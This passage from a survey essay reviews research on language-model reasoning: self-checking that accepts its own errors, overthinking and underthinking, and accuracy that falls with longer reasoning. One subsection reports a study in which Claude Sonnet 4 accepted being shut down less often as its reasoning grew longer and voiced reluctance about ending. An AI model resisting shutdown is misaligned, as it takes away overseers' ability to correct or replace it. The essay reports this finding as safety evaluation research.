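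Models also accept their own wrong answers even when told to check them. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six small vision-language models questions about medical images, then had each model judge answers in a fresh context without being told which model had written them. The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Their odds of accepting their own errors were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high as their odds of accepting other models' errors. If a model accepts 60% of other models' errors, this means it accepts 78% to 93% of its own.

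This is more likely to happen because the judge makes the same mistake as the solver than because of simple favoritism, since the models weren't told whose answers they were judging. When Jin and colleagues hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, it repeated the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases. Such a check is far from independent, so it can't raise the best achievable accuracy by much. Over five rounds of answering and checking, the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset.

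Lu and colleagues found that, on text problems, models gained less from checking their own answers than from checking answers by models of other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, training for reasoning made models accept a larger share of their own wrong answers. Part of that increase may be a selection effect. A model that checks its work before answering has already removed the errors it can detect, so the remaining errors are mostly ones it would accept again. Its measured f can rise even if its judgement hasn't got worse.

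Some studies find that models prefer their own work, mainly in tasks without a clear right answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) reports strong effects in open-ended writing and explanations, especially for one large Qwen3 reasoning model. The effect can depend on who the judge believes wrote the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten judges gave higher scores to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. Without labels, the preference disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that were poor at telling good texts from bad. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found little or no such bias when four models revised answers that a program could check. For maths and code, shared errors are probably a bigger problem than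 self-preference.

Jin and colleagues reduced those errors by narrowing the check. In their method, MirageCheck, the model answers again without seeing its first answer, then turns any disagreement into a specific question about the image. A fresh copy of the model responds to that question without seeing either answer, and its observation decides whether the first answer stands. This lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by 14.6 percentage points compared with the best alternative that also hid the first answer. The same model did every step. The multiplication model similarly learned to check small products it could handle instead of judging the whole result at once.

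## Reflection, overthinking and underthinking

If a reasoning trace is a series of attempts, each attempt should use what the earlier ones found, and the model should use its tokens where they are likely to help. Models often fall short in two ways. They overthink, continuing to reason after it stops being useful, or they underthink, dropping promising lines of reasoning before working them out. Researchers study both problems mostly through "reflection", the passages in which a model re-examines what it has written.

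### What follows the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. They used another model, GPT-OSS-120B, to find every line that stated a possible final answer or was one trivial step away from one. This required recognising what the problem asked for, but not solving it. Human checkers agreed with about 94% of the 426 answers it extracted from a sample of 100 traces.

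The study defines a reflection as the text between one candidate answer and the next. A reflection is confirmatory if a right answer stays right or the same wrong answer returns, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes a right one. Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and for most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Kang and colleagues report that the text after the first candidate took 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The averages in their appendix give a lower range for the tokens, about 15% to 41%.)

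The gains look small partly because most first answers were already right. Reflection raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 81.2% to 84.7%, removing almost a fifth of its errors. Across the eight models, it removed between 7% and 19% of errors. Qwen3-8B's results also differ a lot between problem sets.

| Problems | First answer right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it | Candidates per trace |
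|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 10,723 | 3,676 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 | 70.8 | 12,254 | 3,705 | 3.7 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 7,492 | 3,326 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 2,522 | 2,345 | 6.9 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that models match reflection poorly to difficulty, because they reflect more often on easier problems. Reflections were more numerous on those problems and made up a larger share of the trace, but Qwen3-8B still wrote three times as many tokens on an AIME 2024 problem as on a MATH-500 problem. Reflection also seems to have helped more on MATH-500, where it removed two-thirds of the errors, than on AIME 2024, where it removed almost none. I'd be cautious about the two-thirds figure, because the extractor was wrong about 6% of the time and fewer than 8% of first answers on MATH-500 were wrong. Some of the apparent corrections may therefore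 be first answers that the extractor misread.

Stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate saved 29.9% of the tokens and cost 3.8 points of accuracy. A gentler version, which allowed three candidates on problems where a small classifier expected reflection to help, saved 24.5% and cost 2.9 points. So the discarded text was poor value but not worthless. (Stopping on the verdict of a correctness probe, as in the previous section, lost less accuracy.)

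*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) gives a higher estimate of the waste. It forced 16 answers after every 256 tokens in traces from six open models, and found that on average 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after the point of highest measured accuracy. This probably overstates overthinking, because accuracy estimates based on 16 answers are noisy. If a trace's true accuracy were flat, its highest measured point would fall at random, on average halfway through, and half of the tokens would count as overthinking even though accuracy never fell.

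### Search before the first answer

A model that makes few corrections after its first candidate answer may still have searched usefully before it. The extractor skips intermediate results and abandoned approaches by design. In the earlier example of factoring 8,051, the failed attempt with 7 produces no candidate answer, so the extractor would record the model as right the first time. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B wrote over 12,000 tokens before its first candidate, and it could have tried and dropped several methods in that space.

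Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning (RL). Better first answers raised accuracy by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while reflection added only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They take this to mean that RL mainly improves the first answer. But the first answer may improve because the model guesses better or because it searches better before committing to an answer, and their measure can't distinguish between the two.

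Another of their experiments does count against the second explanation, at least for imitation. They cut off correct traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, then trained models on equal amounts of text from each set. The models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. They used about as many tokens as before to reach those answers, so they weren't searching for longer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the extra reflections had shown the models more ways to approach a problem.

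Training models on examples of corrections didn't teach them to correct themselves. Kang and colleagues varied the share of training traces that contained a real correction from 0% to 100%. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between about 4% and 6%. Kumar and colleagues had similarly found that Gemini hardly improved by imitating successful corrections.

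### Whether later steps build on earlier ones

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. It used logic, arithmetic and planning puzzles in which a program can determine at any point whether a correct solution is still reachable. A language model labelled each step of Qwen3-8B's traces by the step's function, such as deriving a result, checking one or closing off a branch. A program then arranged the steps into a tree showing which earlier result each depends on.

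When the model derived a result again, later steps rarely used the repeated derivation. When it re-checked a result although nothing relevant had changed, it changed its verdict in under 5% of cases. The checks caught fewer than a third of the steps that didn't follow from what the model had established. But all the kinds of repetition counted took up only about 3% of the tokens. Dead ends took up a larger share of the traces that ran out of budget.

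A model can also seem to fix an error without doing so. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, interrupted Qwen3-8B with a prompt signalling an error early in its trace. During its first solution, the model corrected the error 67.1% of the time. During later solutions, it edited the text but still relied on the error 64.2% of the time, and left the error alone 31.1% of the time. Only about 5% of the later cases were real corrections, which counts against the idea that later attempts benefit from earlier ones.

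Jiang and colleagues go further and say the first solution is usually the best, because later ones turn right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. But Kang and colleagues found that all eight of their models did slightly better on AIME 2025 with the final answer than with the first. The two groups may be counting different things, since a model can write a faulty second solution and still submit the first.

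### First impressions

Some needless checking seems to start when a model's first guess conflicts with the answer it reaches by reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had three reasoning models answer each question immediately, 64 times, and compared these guesses with the answer each model gave after reasoning. Asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", DeepSeek-R1 guessed 2, counted 3, and then kept rechecking its count. On the three sets of questions they highlight, traces were 21% to 43% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses and final answer differed most. The text before the first answer in the trace was about equally long in the groups they compared, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the extra length.

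Researchers tested for a causal link with two interventions on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In the first, they deleted the question from the context as soon as the model had reached an answer. The text after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, while accuracy barely fell on the easy tasks and rose on the hard ones. The rise on AIME 2025, from 36.7% to 46.7%, amounts to three problems. But deleting the question also stops the model from checking its answer against the question, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the hunch. The second intervention, which isolates it better, was to fine-tune the model on false statements about the letter counts it would later be asked for. Its answers then averaged 455 tokens, against 356 after training on false statements about other items. Training on true statements about those letter counts instead shortened the answers, which averaged 412 tokens, against 601 after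 training on true statements about other items.

It's reasonable to check when two estimates disagree, but the model gives too much weight to the less accurate one. On the letter-counting task, R1's instant guesses were right 55.8% of the time and its reasoned answers 99.2%, so it should have given a conflicting guess very little weight.

### Underthinking

In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) described the opposite failure in DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. They used a language model to divide each trace into "thoughts" wherever the approach really changed. On average, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than right ones and 418% more changes of approach.

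Their underthinking score measures how much of a wrong answer came after a thought that could have succeeded:

score = average over wrong answers of (1 − T̂/T)

The score is 1 − T̂/T, where T is the length of the whole response in tokens and T̂ is the length up to the end of the first promising thought. If no thought was promising, T̂ = T and the response scores zero. In one response of 7,681 tokens, the first promising thought ended after 411, so the score was 1 − 411/7,681 = 0.946. On AIME 2024, the average score was 0.65 for QwQ and 0.37 for R1.

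The finding that over 70% of wrong answers contain a correct thought is weaker than it sounds, because the models that judged the thoughts made mistakes. Two R1 distillations, which could see the correct answer, judged which thoughts were promising, and in a validation test they accepted about 18% of the wrong ones. If those mistakes are independent, a trace with ten wrong thoughts has an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges call promising. Hard problems may also cause both the wrong answers and the switching between thoughts.

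A better test is to reduce the switching and see whether accuracy improves. Wang and colleagues did this while the model was writing, by lowering the logits of words such as "alternatively":

new logit = logit − α, for a switching word within β tokens of the start of the current thought

All other logits stay the same. The values α = 3 and β = 600 were chosen on older AIME problems. Subtracting 3 from a word's logit divides its odds by about 20, so a 30% chance of switching drops to about 2%. The penalty ends after 600 tokens.

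| Model | Problems | Switching words per trace | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3 → 44.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | GPQA-Diamond | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6 → 59.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | MATH-500, hardest level | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1 → 83.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4 → 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8 → 74.8 |

Accuracy rose every time, but the largest gain came where switching fell least, and R1 gained one point from losing more than half of its switching words. If premature switching caused most wrong answers, one would expect more. (Asking R1 in the prompt to finish each idea lowered its accuracy slightly.)

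Li and colleagues' trees suggest why the penalty is so imprecise. Half of the steps flagged as underthinking on the basis of switching words left a branch that was already dead, so penalising those words suppresses sensible switches about as often as premature ones. They also found that abandoning a live branch mostly wasted tokens, because Qwen3-8B usually reached the answer anyway, by going back or by another route, after spending a median of 21% of the trace elsewhere. But human experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as underthinking, so this estimate is unreliable too.

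### Judging the line before dropping it

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSwitch*, tried to block only the bad switches. When a switching phrase appears, a separate reward model scores the thought the reasoning model is about to leave. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the switch, goes back to the end of that thought and inserts an instruction to pursue it further. It does this at most three times per problem.

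SmartSwitch raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 40.0% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. With the switching penalty, the 1.5B model reached 31.3%. Intervening at every switch lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%, so selecting switches by score appears to matter.

These gains depend on the exact threshold. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% at a threshold of 0.70 but 43.3% at 0.69 or 0.71, below the 55.5% it scored without SmartSwitch. QwQ-32B also did worse than its baseline at every threshold except 0.70. A real effect shouldn't disappear when the threshold changes by 0.01. Zhang and colleagues say they averaged 32 responses per problem, yet every SmartSwitch score on the two AIME sets is a whole number of problems out of 30, as a single run would give. They most likely picked a threshold that happened to do well on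 the test problems. Newer work such as *SteadyThought* (2026) trains models to persist with promising thoughts instead of intervening as they write.

### Poor exploration or the look of reflection

In the slot-machine analogy, underthinking is leaving a machine after one unlucky pull, and overthinking is testing other machines long after one has proved best. Both would be errors in deciding when to explore and when to exploit. Plain outcome rewards could easily produce overthinking because they don't penalize tokens within the budget. A check that changes only one verdict in 20 is still worth making under these rewards if the change is usually for the better. Such checks become wasteful only when someone has to pay for the tokens or wait for them.

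Alternatively, the model may be imitating careful reasoners in its training text, writing "Wait, let me check" whether or not it has anything to check. In that case, it isn't deciding when to reflect. The confirmatory reflections and fake corrections fit this explanation well, as does a test from 2025. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) asked eight models to invent trick questions, criticise their own failures and try again. About 85% of the failed retries broke the same rule as before, though those models reflected on request between separate attempts, not within one trace.

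The two readings differ on whether reflection depends on the state of the problem. If it is only style, it should appear as often when the model is sure as when it isn't. Boppana and colleagues used their probes to identify R1 traces in which the model was at least 90% confident of its final answer from start to finish. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared twice as often in the other traces. Dang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment also suggests that reflection is more than style, since changing the hunch changed the amount of checking.

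In another test, *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) blocked "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and about 30 other words in two small R1 distillations. With the words blocked, the larger model did slightly better on three of four benchmarks, and a language-model judge found that it still often checked its work. In one response, it wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding and reread the problem. A cap of 4,096 tokens makes the maths results hard to interpret, but the model clearly can check its work without these words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, described earlier, found reversals in a model that writes no reasoning at all, which is hard to explain if models are only imitating phrases.

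I think the evidence favours poor exploration over pure imitation. Uncertainty does influence when a model reflects, but the reflection is often too weak to catch the error, especially late in a trace. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that changes of approach that models made by themselves were rare and tended to go with lower accuracy, while changes triggered from outside improved accuracy, most of all when the model was uncertain. So reconsidering can help these models, but they don't reliably do it when it would help. We can't measure how often they do by counting reflective phrases, so *AhaPro* (2026) separates reflective wording from real changes in the state of the reasoning.

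### Adjustable effort

Most of these trace studies used open models from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since let users set the amount of reasoning. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, Google's Gemini has a similar control, and the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 offer low, high and max. Raising the effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average over eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% but used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Users can now choose how to balance accuracy against token use, a trade-off that outcome rewards did not specify.

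The model still has to allocate its tokens across problems. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested this with 125 interactive visual puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Raising the effort level helped only some of the four models. Among ten models at medium effort, those that reasoned longest on average succeeded least often (a correlation of −0.75). The stronger models reasoned much longer on hard puzzles than on easy ones, while the weaker models reasoned for almost the same length on both. The sample is small, and weak models may write more because they get stuck, but the results suggest that good allocation comes with ability rather than with the effort setting. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) found that an AI agent with access to tools reasoned more without a matching gain on some tasks and reasoned too little on others.

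A lower setting should cut needless checks, but it could make underthinking more harmful. Qwen3-8B often recovered after dropping a good line of reasoning because it had enough tokens left to return to it or find another approach. A model with a tight token limit may not have enough left to recover.

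## When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Unnecessary reflection wastes tokens, and longer reasoning can also lead a model away from the right answer. When accuracy falls as the reasoning trace grows longer, researchers call it inverse scaling in test-time compute. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises with length, peaks and then declines. But the studies behind that curve varied different things, and only some of them show that the extra reasoning caused the decline.

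### Three claims about length

The weakest claim is that long traces are less accurate than short ones. This can happen simply because hard problems lead to both longer traces and more errors. Suppose a model solves easy problems 95% of the time in 2,000 tokens and hard ones 40% of the time in 10,000. Its long traces are much less accurate, even if stopping at 2,000 tokens would cut its accuracy on the hard problems to 10%. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) found that wrong answers to image problems that need reasoning came with longer traces, and attributed this to the problems' difficulty.

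Another claim is that forcing a model to continue reasoning lowers its accuracy. To test this, researchers add "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop, then compare its accuracy with and without the added word. Both conditions use the same problems, so difficulty can't explain a decline. But the model is continuing from a word it didn't generate, so the result may not apply to traces it extends on its own.

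For reading traces as search, the most important claim is that a model's own extra reasoning on a problem causes errors. Researchers can test this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing the longer ones with the shorter ones. This removes differences between questions, but it doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, because a model that has taken a wrong turn may write more while it tries to recover. A study by He and colleagues used this design and found that answers could be too short as well as too long. Cutting a single trace at many points and forcing an answer at each gives better evidence of cause, since it can show that the model had the right answer and then lost it, though this depends on how well a forced answer reflects the model's reasoning at that point.

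### Tasks designed to make long reasoning fail

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on five main tasks where they suspected long reasoning would make answers worse. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, the prompt gave most models a token budget and told them to use all of it, with keywords from "think" to "ultrathink". For the OpenAI models, the researchers also used the built-in low, medium and high settings. In the natural setup, the prompt mentioned no budget. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers ranked the five answers by length and averaged accuracy at each rank.

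| Task | Controlled setup: longer on request | Natural setup: longer of five answers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with irrelevant maths | Claude models declined; Qwen3 and QwQ improved | Claude and open models declined, o4-mini slightly |
| Counting with irrelevant Python code | Claude models and Qwen3 declined; OpenAI models improved | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 declined; most others changed little |
| Counting questions phrased like famous paradoxes | Claude models, QwQ and R1 declined | Claude models, QwQ and R1 declined |
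| Predicting students' grades, without examples | Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 declined; Qwen3 improved | Only Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly declined |
| Zebra logic puzzles | Claude models and o3-mini mostly improved; others mixed | All nine declined |

Each counting question mentions an apple and an orange, adds up to five distracting statements about probabilities or snippets of code, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. With the maths distractors, Opus 4 was nearly always right without reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its traces got longer. In the natural setup with five distractors, R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. In the traces, models consider the simple answer and then return to the distractors, apparently trying to use every piece of information in the prompt.

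The paradox questions test another habit, solving a familiar problem instead of answering the question asked. In one, a room of *n* people has a 50.7% chance of containing a shared birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and began to solve it. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractors, probably because the distractors made the paradox harder to recognise.

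In the grades task, the models predicted students' grades from details such as sleep, stress and study hours. Study hours predict the real grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress. When the models were also given 8 or 16 examples of other students with their grades, accuracy stopped declining with longer reasoning for every model except o3-mini.

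The Zebra puzzles, in which the solver fills a grid by combining clues, show why the two setups should be interpreted separately. All nine models did worse on their longer answers when the prompt didn't specify how much to reason, yet several improved when it asked for more reasoning. If length itself caused the errors, asking for more reasoning should have hurt those models too. Gema and colleagues suggest that models explore in a less focused way without such instructions, and the longest traces in that setup contain a lot of second-guessing. It seems at least as likely that the traces became long because the model was already stuck.

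The Claude results on the counting tasks are better evidence of harm. Accuracy fell in both setups, and in the controlled one the researchers set the budget, so it didn't depend on how confused the model was. Telling a model to "ultrathink" might itself suggest that a trivial question is hard, but the two Claude 4 models also became less accurate with a third version of the prompt, which told them they didn't need to use the whole budget.

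### Where accuracy did not fall

Gema and colleagues found no such decline on four sets of school arithmetic problems (MultiArith, ASDiv, GSM8K and GSM-IC), although GSM-IC also contains irrelevant information. They tested only three models on these problems, and the traces stayed under 1,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about long traces. On nine tasks where larger models had once done worse than smaller ones, accuracy mostly stayed flat or improved with more reasoning. Distractors about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment lowered accuracy on the counting questions by at most about 2 points. Distractors seem to hurt accuracy when they look like part of the problem.

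### Statements about being switched off

The same study used 15 sets of multiple-choice questions about safety-relevant attitudes, such as seeking power or accepting changes to one's goals. Most trends were flat or noisy. The clearest was on Survival Instinct, a set that includes a question about how the model feels about developers unplugging it in favour of a better assistant. The share of answers in which Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. For o3 the share rose from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71–72%.

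Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny any sense of self-preservation. With a long reasoning budget, it described reluctance about ending, though it often doubted whether the reluctance was real. A drop of 13 points across 953 questions is too large to be sampling noise, but Gema and colleagues picked out this task because its trend was clear. The questions also measure what a model says about an imagined situation, and a model may act differently when something is at stake. Even so, a safety test run only with short reasoning can miss answers that appear with long reasoning.

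### Distractors that reverse the trend

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of distractors to 11 existing benchmarks: random documents, random chat histories, and "hard negatives", which are texts that resemble the question but don't help answer it. With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0, a drop of 38.3%. The paper's headline drop of up to 80% is for an R1 distillation with 8 billion parameters, and it is calculated with the harmonic mean, which a single very low score can sharply reduce. That model's ordinary average score fell by about 45%.

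Lee and colleagues ranked five answers to each question by length, as in Gema's natural setup. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on Musique, which requires combining facts from several documents, and on TauBench-Retail, a simulated customer-service task. They were less accurate on a test of social bias and a set of logic problems. With hard negatives as distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four tasks.

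This has the same weakness as every ranking by length, since a distractor could cause both the error and the extra text. But it does show that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on what else is in the context. Traces also got longer and accuracy fell as the distractors became more similar to the question. Longer distractors didn't lengthen the output, so the models weren't writing more just because they had more to read.

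### Answers that flip from right to wrong

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, studied when models abandon correct answers. They forced two open models, R1-32B and s1-32B, to reason for set lengths between 500 and 16,000 tokens. On 60 AIME problems, R1-32B's accuracy rose from 37.8% at 2,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000. On GPQA-Diamond, its accuracy peaked at 10,000 tokens.

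They also counted flips, meaning changes in an answer's correctness from one token budget to the next. Flips from right to wrong began to outnumber flips from wrong to right at about 2,000 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems and at about 8,000 on the hardest.

A simple model shows why easy problems might turn first. Suppose that each further round of reasoning changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability *a*, and a wrong answer to a right one with probability *b*. After many rounds, accuracy approaches

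b ÷ (a + b)

wherever it started. With a = 0.02 and b = 0.06 the limit is 75%. Ten rounds would lower accuracy from 95% to about 84% on easy problems and raise it from 40% to about 60% on hard ones. In reality *a* and *b* will differ between problems, but a model that starts close to 100%, as on Gema's counting questions, has almost nothing to gain from another round.

The exact thresholds are doubtful because the paper's flip counts don't match its accuracy figures. For R1-32B on AIME, Zhou and colleagues count 43 flips to right answers and 61 to wrong ones from 8,000 tokens onwards. By those counts, accuracy should have fallen between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, but the reported accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%.

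They also tried to show that forcing did not cause the drop in accuracy, by noting that traces that were naturally longer than 8,000 tokens lost accuracy at a similar rate. But this compares different problems, so difficulty could explain the result. Their reading of 80 flips is more useful. In 54 cases the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it, in 16 it made a mistake while trying another method, and in 10 the text became repetitive.

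### Harmful and merely wordy overthinking

*Thinking Past the Answer* separates two outcomes by forcing an answer after every line of a trace. If the model reaches the right answer, continues and still ends with it, the overthinking is verbose. If it ends with a wrong answer, the overthinking is harmful. Across several models for image problems, about 10% of traces were harmful. Text-only models had higher rates:

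| Model and problems | No reasoning (%) | Full trace (%) | Stopped at first right answer (%) | Harmful traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

Stopping at the first right answer requires the answer key, and it counts lucky guesses as solutions. A model that guessed blindly among four options after each of ten lines would hit the right one at least once 94% of the time. The paper's response is that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though lucky guesses should be rarer on free-form questions. This is a fair point, but free-form questions may also be harder, so more answers would end up wrong and could be counted as harmed by overthinking.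 The true rate of harm is probably well below those in the table.

A stopping rule that didn't use the answer key ended the trace once two further steps had left the answer unchanged. It cut the average length from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 63.2%. The share of harmful traces rose from 10.1% to 14.1%, apparently because some models would have returned to the right answer later.

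In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, the six models' final accuracy averaged 5.6 to 13.4 points below the highest accuracy measured along the trace. Noise inflates this gap, as it inflated the paper's estimate of wasted tokens. Most late steps changed nothing, and the gap varied a lot between traces that the same model wrote for the same question.

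### Regret that keeps growing

On an inverse-scaling task, each new episode of reasoning adds more to the cumulative regret than the one before, whereas in useful reasoning each adds less. If a model would always answer correctly without reasoning, but its chance of success falls to 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 over three episodes, those episodes add 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 to the regret. The comparator for regret is unknown, but this hardly matters here because the same model gets nearly everything right without reasoning. A progress reward would be negative for all three episodes, so in principle MRT could teach a model to stop reasoning early on such tasks. However, Qu and colleagues used MRT to train models only on ordinary maths problems.

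Gema's curves don't measure regret directly, since they compare whole answers of different lengths. Measuring regret requires forced answers from a single trace, which introduce uncertainty.

### Keeping a long search stable

If the accumulated text causes the trouble, removing some of it should help. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking Long, but Short* with Min-Seek, which needs no training. After the model writes its first solution, the software repeatedly adds "Wait" to make it think again. In ordinary forced continuation, each new thought can draw on all the earlier ones, but Min-Seek keeps only the problem, the first solution and the shortest later thought in the model's working memory. They keep the shortest because in long thoughts the model is more often struggling with an earlier mistake.

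The tests covered two R1 distillations and five sets of problems, and each score is the model's accuracy divided by its accuracy in a normal run. With ordinary forcing, the 1.5-billion-parameter model peaked at 1.07 after two extra thoughts and then declined. With Min-Seek, it settled at about 1.14 after 100 or more extra thoughts. The 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 1.09 with ordinary forcing and stayed above 1.09 with Min-Seek, even after 100 thoughts.

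This stability comes partly from the design. A new thought enters the memory only if it is shorter than the stored one, so after a while the memory hardly changes. But the same models got worse when they could see all the earlier text, so that text was probably part of the problem. The Reasoning Cache results fit this explanation, since short summaries worked better than the full previous response.

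Even where forced continuation helps, it may be a poor use of tokens. Ghosal et al. (2025) argue in *Does Thinking More Always Help?* that the apparent gains reflect the model's uncertainty and how researchers score it, rather than better reasoning. A majority vote over independent attempts was up to 20% more accurate than forced continuation with the same token budget.

### What causes the decline

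A faulty self-check explains many of the flips. A weak check normally limits how high accuracy can go, but one that rejects right answers can also lower it. Zhou and colleagues found rejections of this kind. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compared right and wrong traces of similar length from a small Nemotron model, and the wrong ones contained more repeated calculation and self-contradiction. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, a language model labelled the errors in 4,842 harmful traces. It classed most of them as faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and few as arithmetic mistakes.

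Irrelevant material better explains the distractor results. On Gema's counting questions, Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's attention to the distractors was much higher when it answered wrongly. Attention weights alone don't prove that the distractors caused the errors, but adding or removing them changes accuracy.

The lack of a reward for stopping during training only partly explains why longer reasoning can make answers worse. An outcome reward doesn't penalize needless checks, but it does penalize a model for reasoning its way from a right answer to a wrong one, at least on the problems used in training. Those problems may rarely include trivial questions surrounded by misleading detail, and using every number given usually helps on exam problems.

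Lee and colleagues' training runs give this idea some support. Rewarding success on problems that include distractors helps, but it doesn't reliably teach a model what to ignore. Qwen3-4B's average score with hard negatives rose from 24.6 to 31.5 after training on such problems with an outcome reward, and to 33.4 with an added reward for identifying the useful information. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the outcome reward added only 0.7 points, and both rewards together added 2.8.

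### Older and newer models

Most of this evidence comes from older models. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on 2026 models. The distractor study used Gemini 2.5 and open models from the same period, and the flip and Min-Seek studies used smaller open models. Tests of newer models have mostly been simpler comparisons between effort settings.

| Model | Task | Change in effort | Accuracy (%) |
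|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Choosing word meanings | Low to extra high | 95.0 → 95.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | Choosing word meanings | Low to high | 93.1 → 92.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | Coding | High to max | 31.4 → 34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Medical questions | None to medium | 74.9 → 81.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medical questions | Low to high | 83.1 → 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medical questions with false context | Low to high | 32.6 → 29.9 |

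The word-meaning results come from *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), the coding result from *Exstill*, and the medical results from *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026). *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests words whose meaning depends on context. In its results, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each became less accurate at one step up in effort. The declines were small for the first two, whose accuracy varied by less than 2.5 points across all effort levels. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 94.2% at its extra-high setting.

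The false context in the medical study is the closest match to Gema's distractors. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered more ordinary questions correctly (77.6%, up from 71.0%), but false context also misled it more often (54.0% of the time, up from 37.5%). GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly harder to mislead. Some model families were therefore still susceptible to distractors in 2026.

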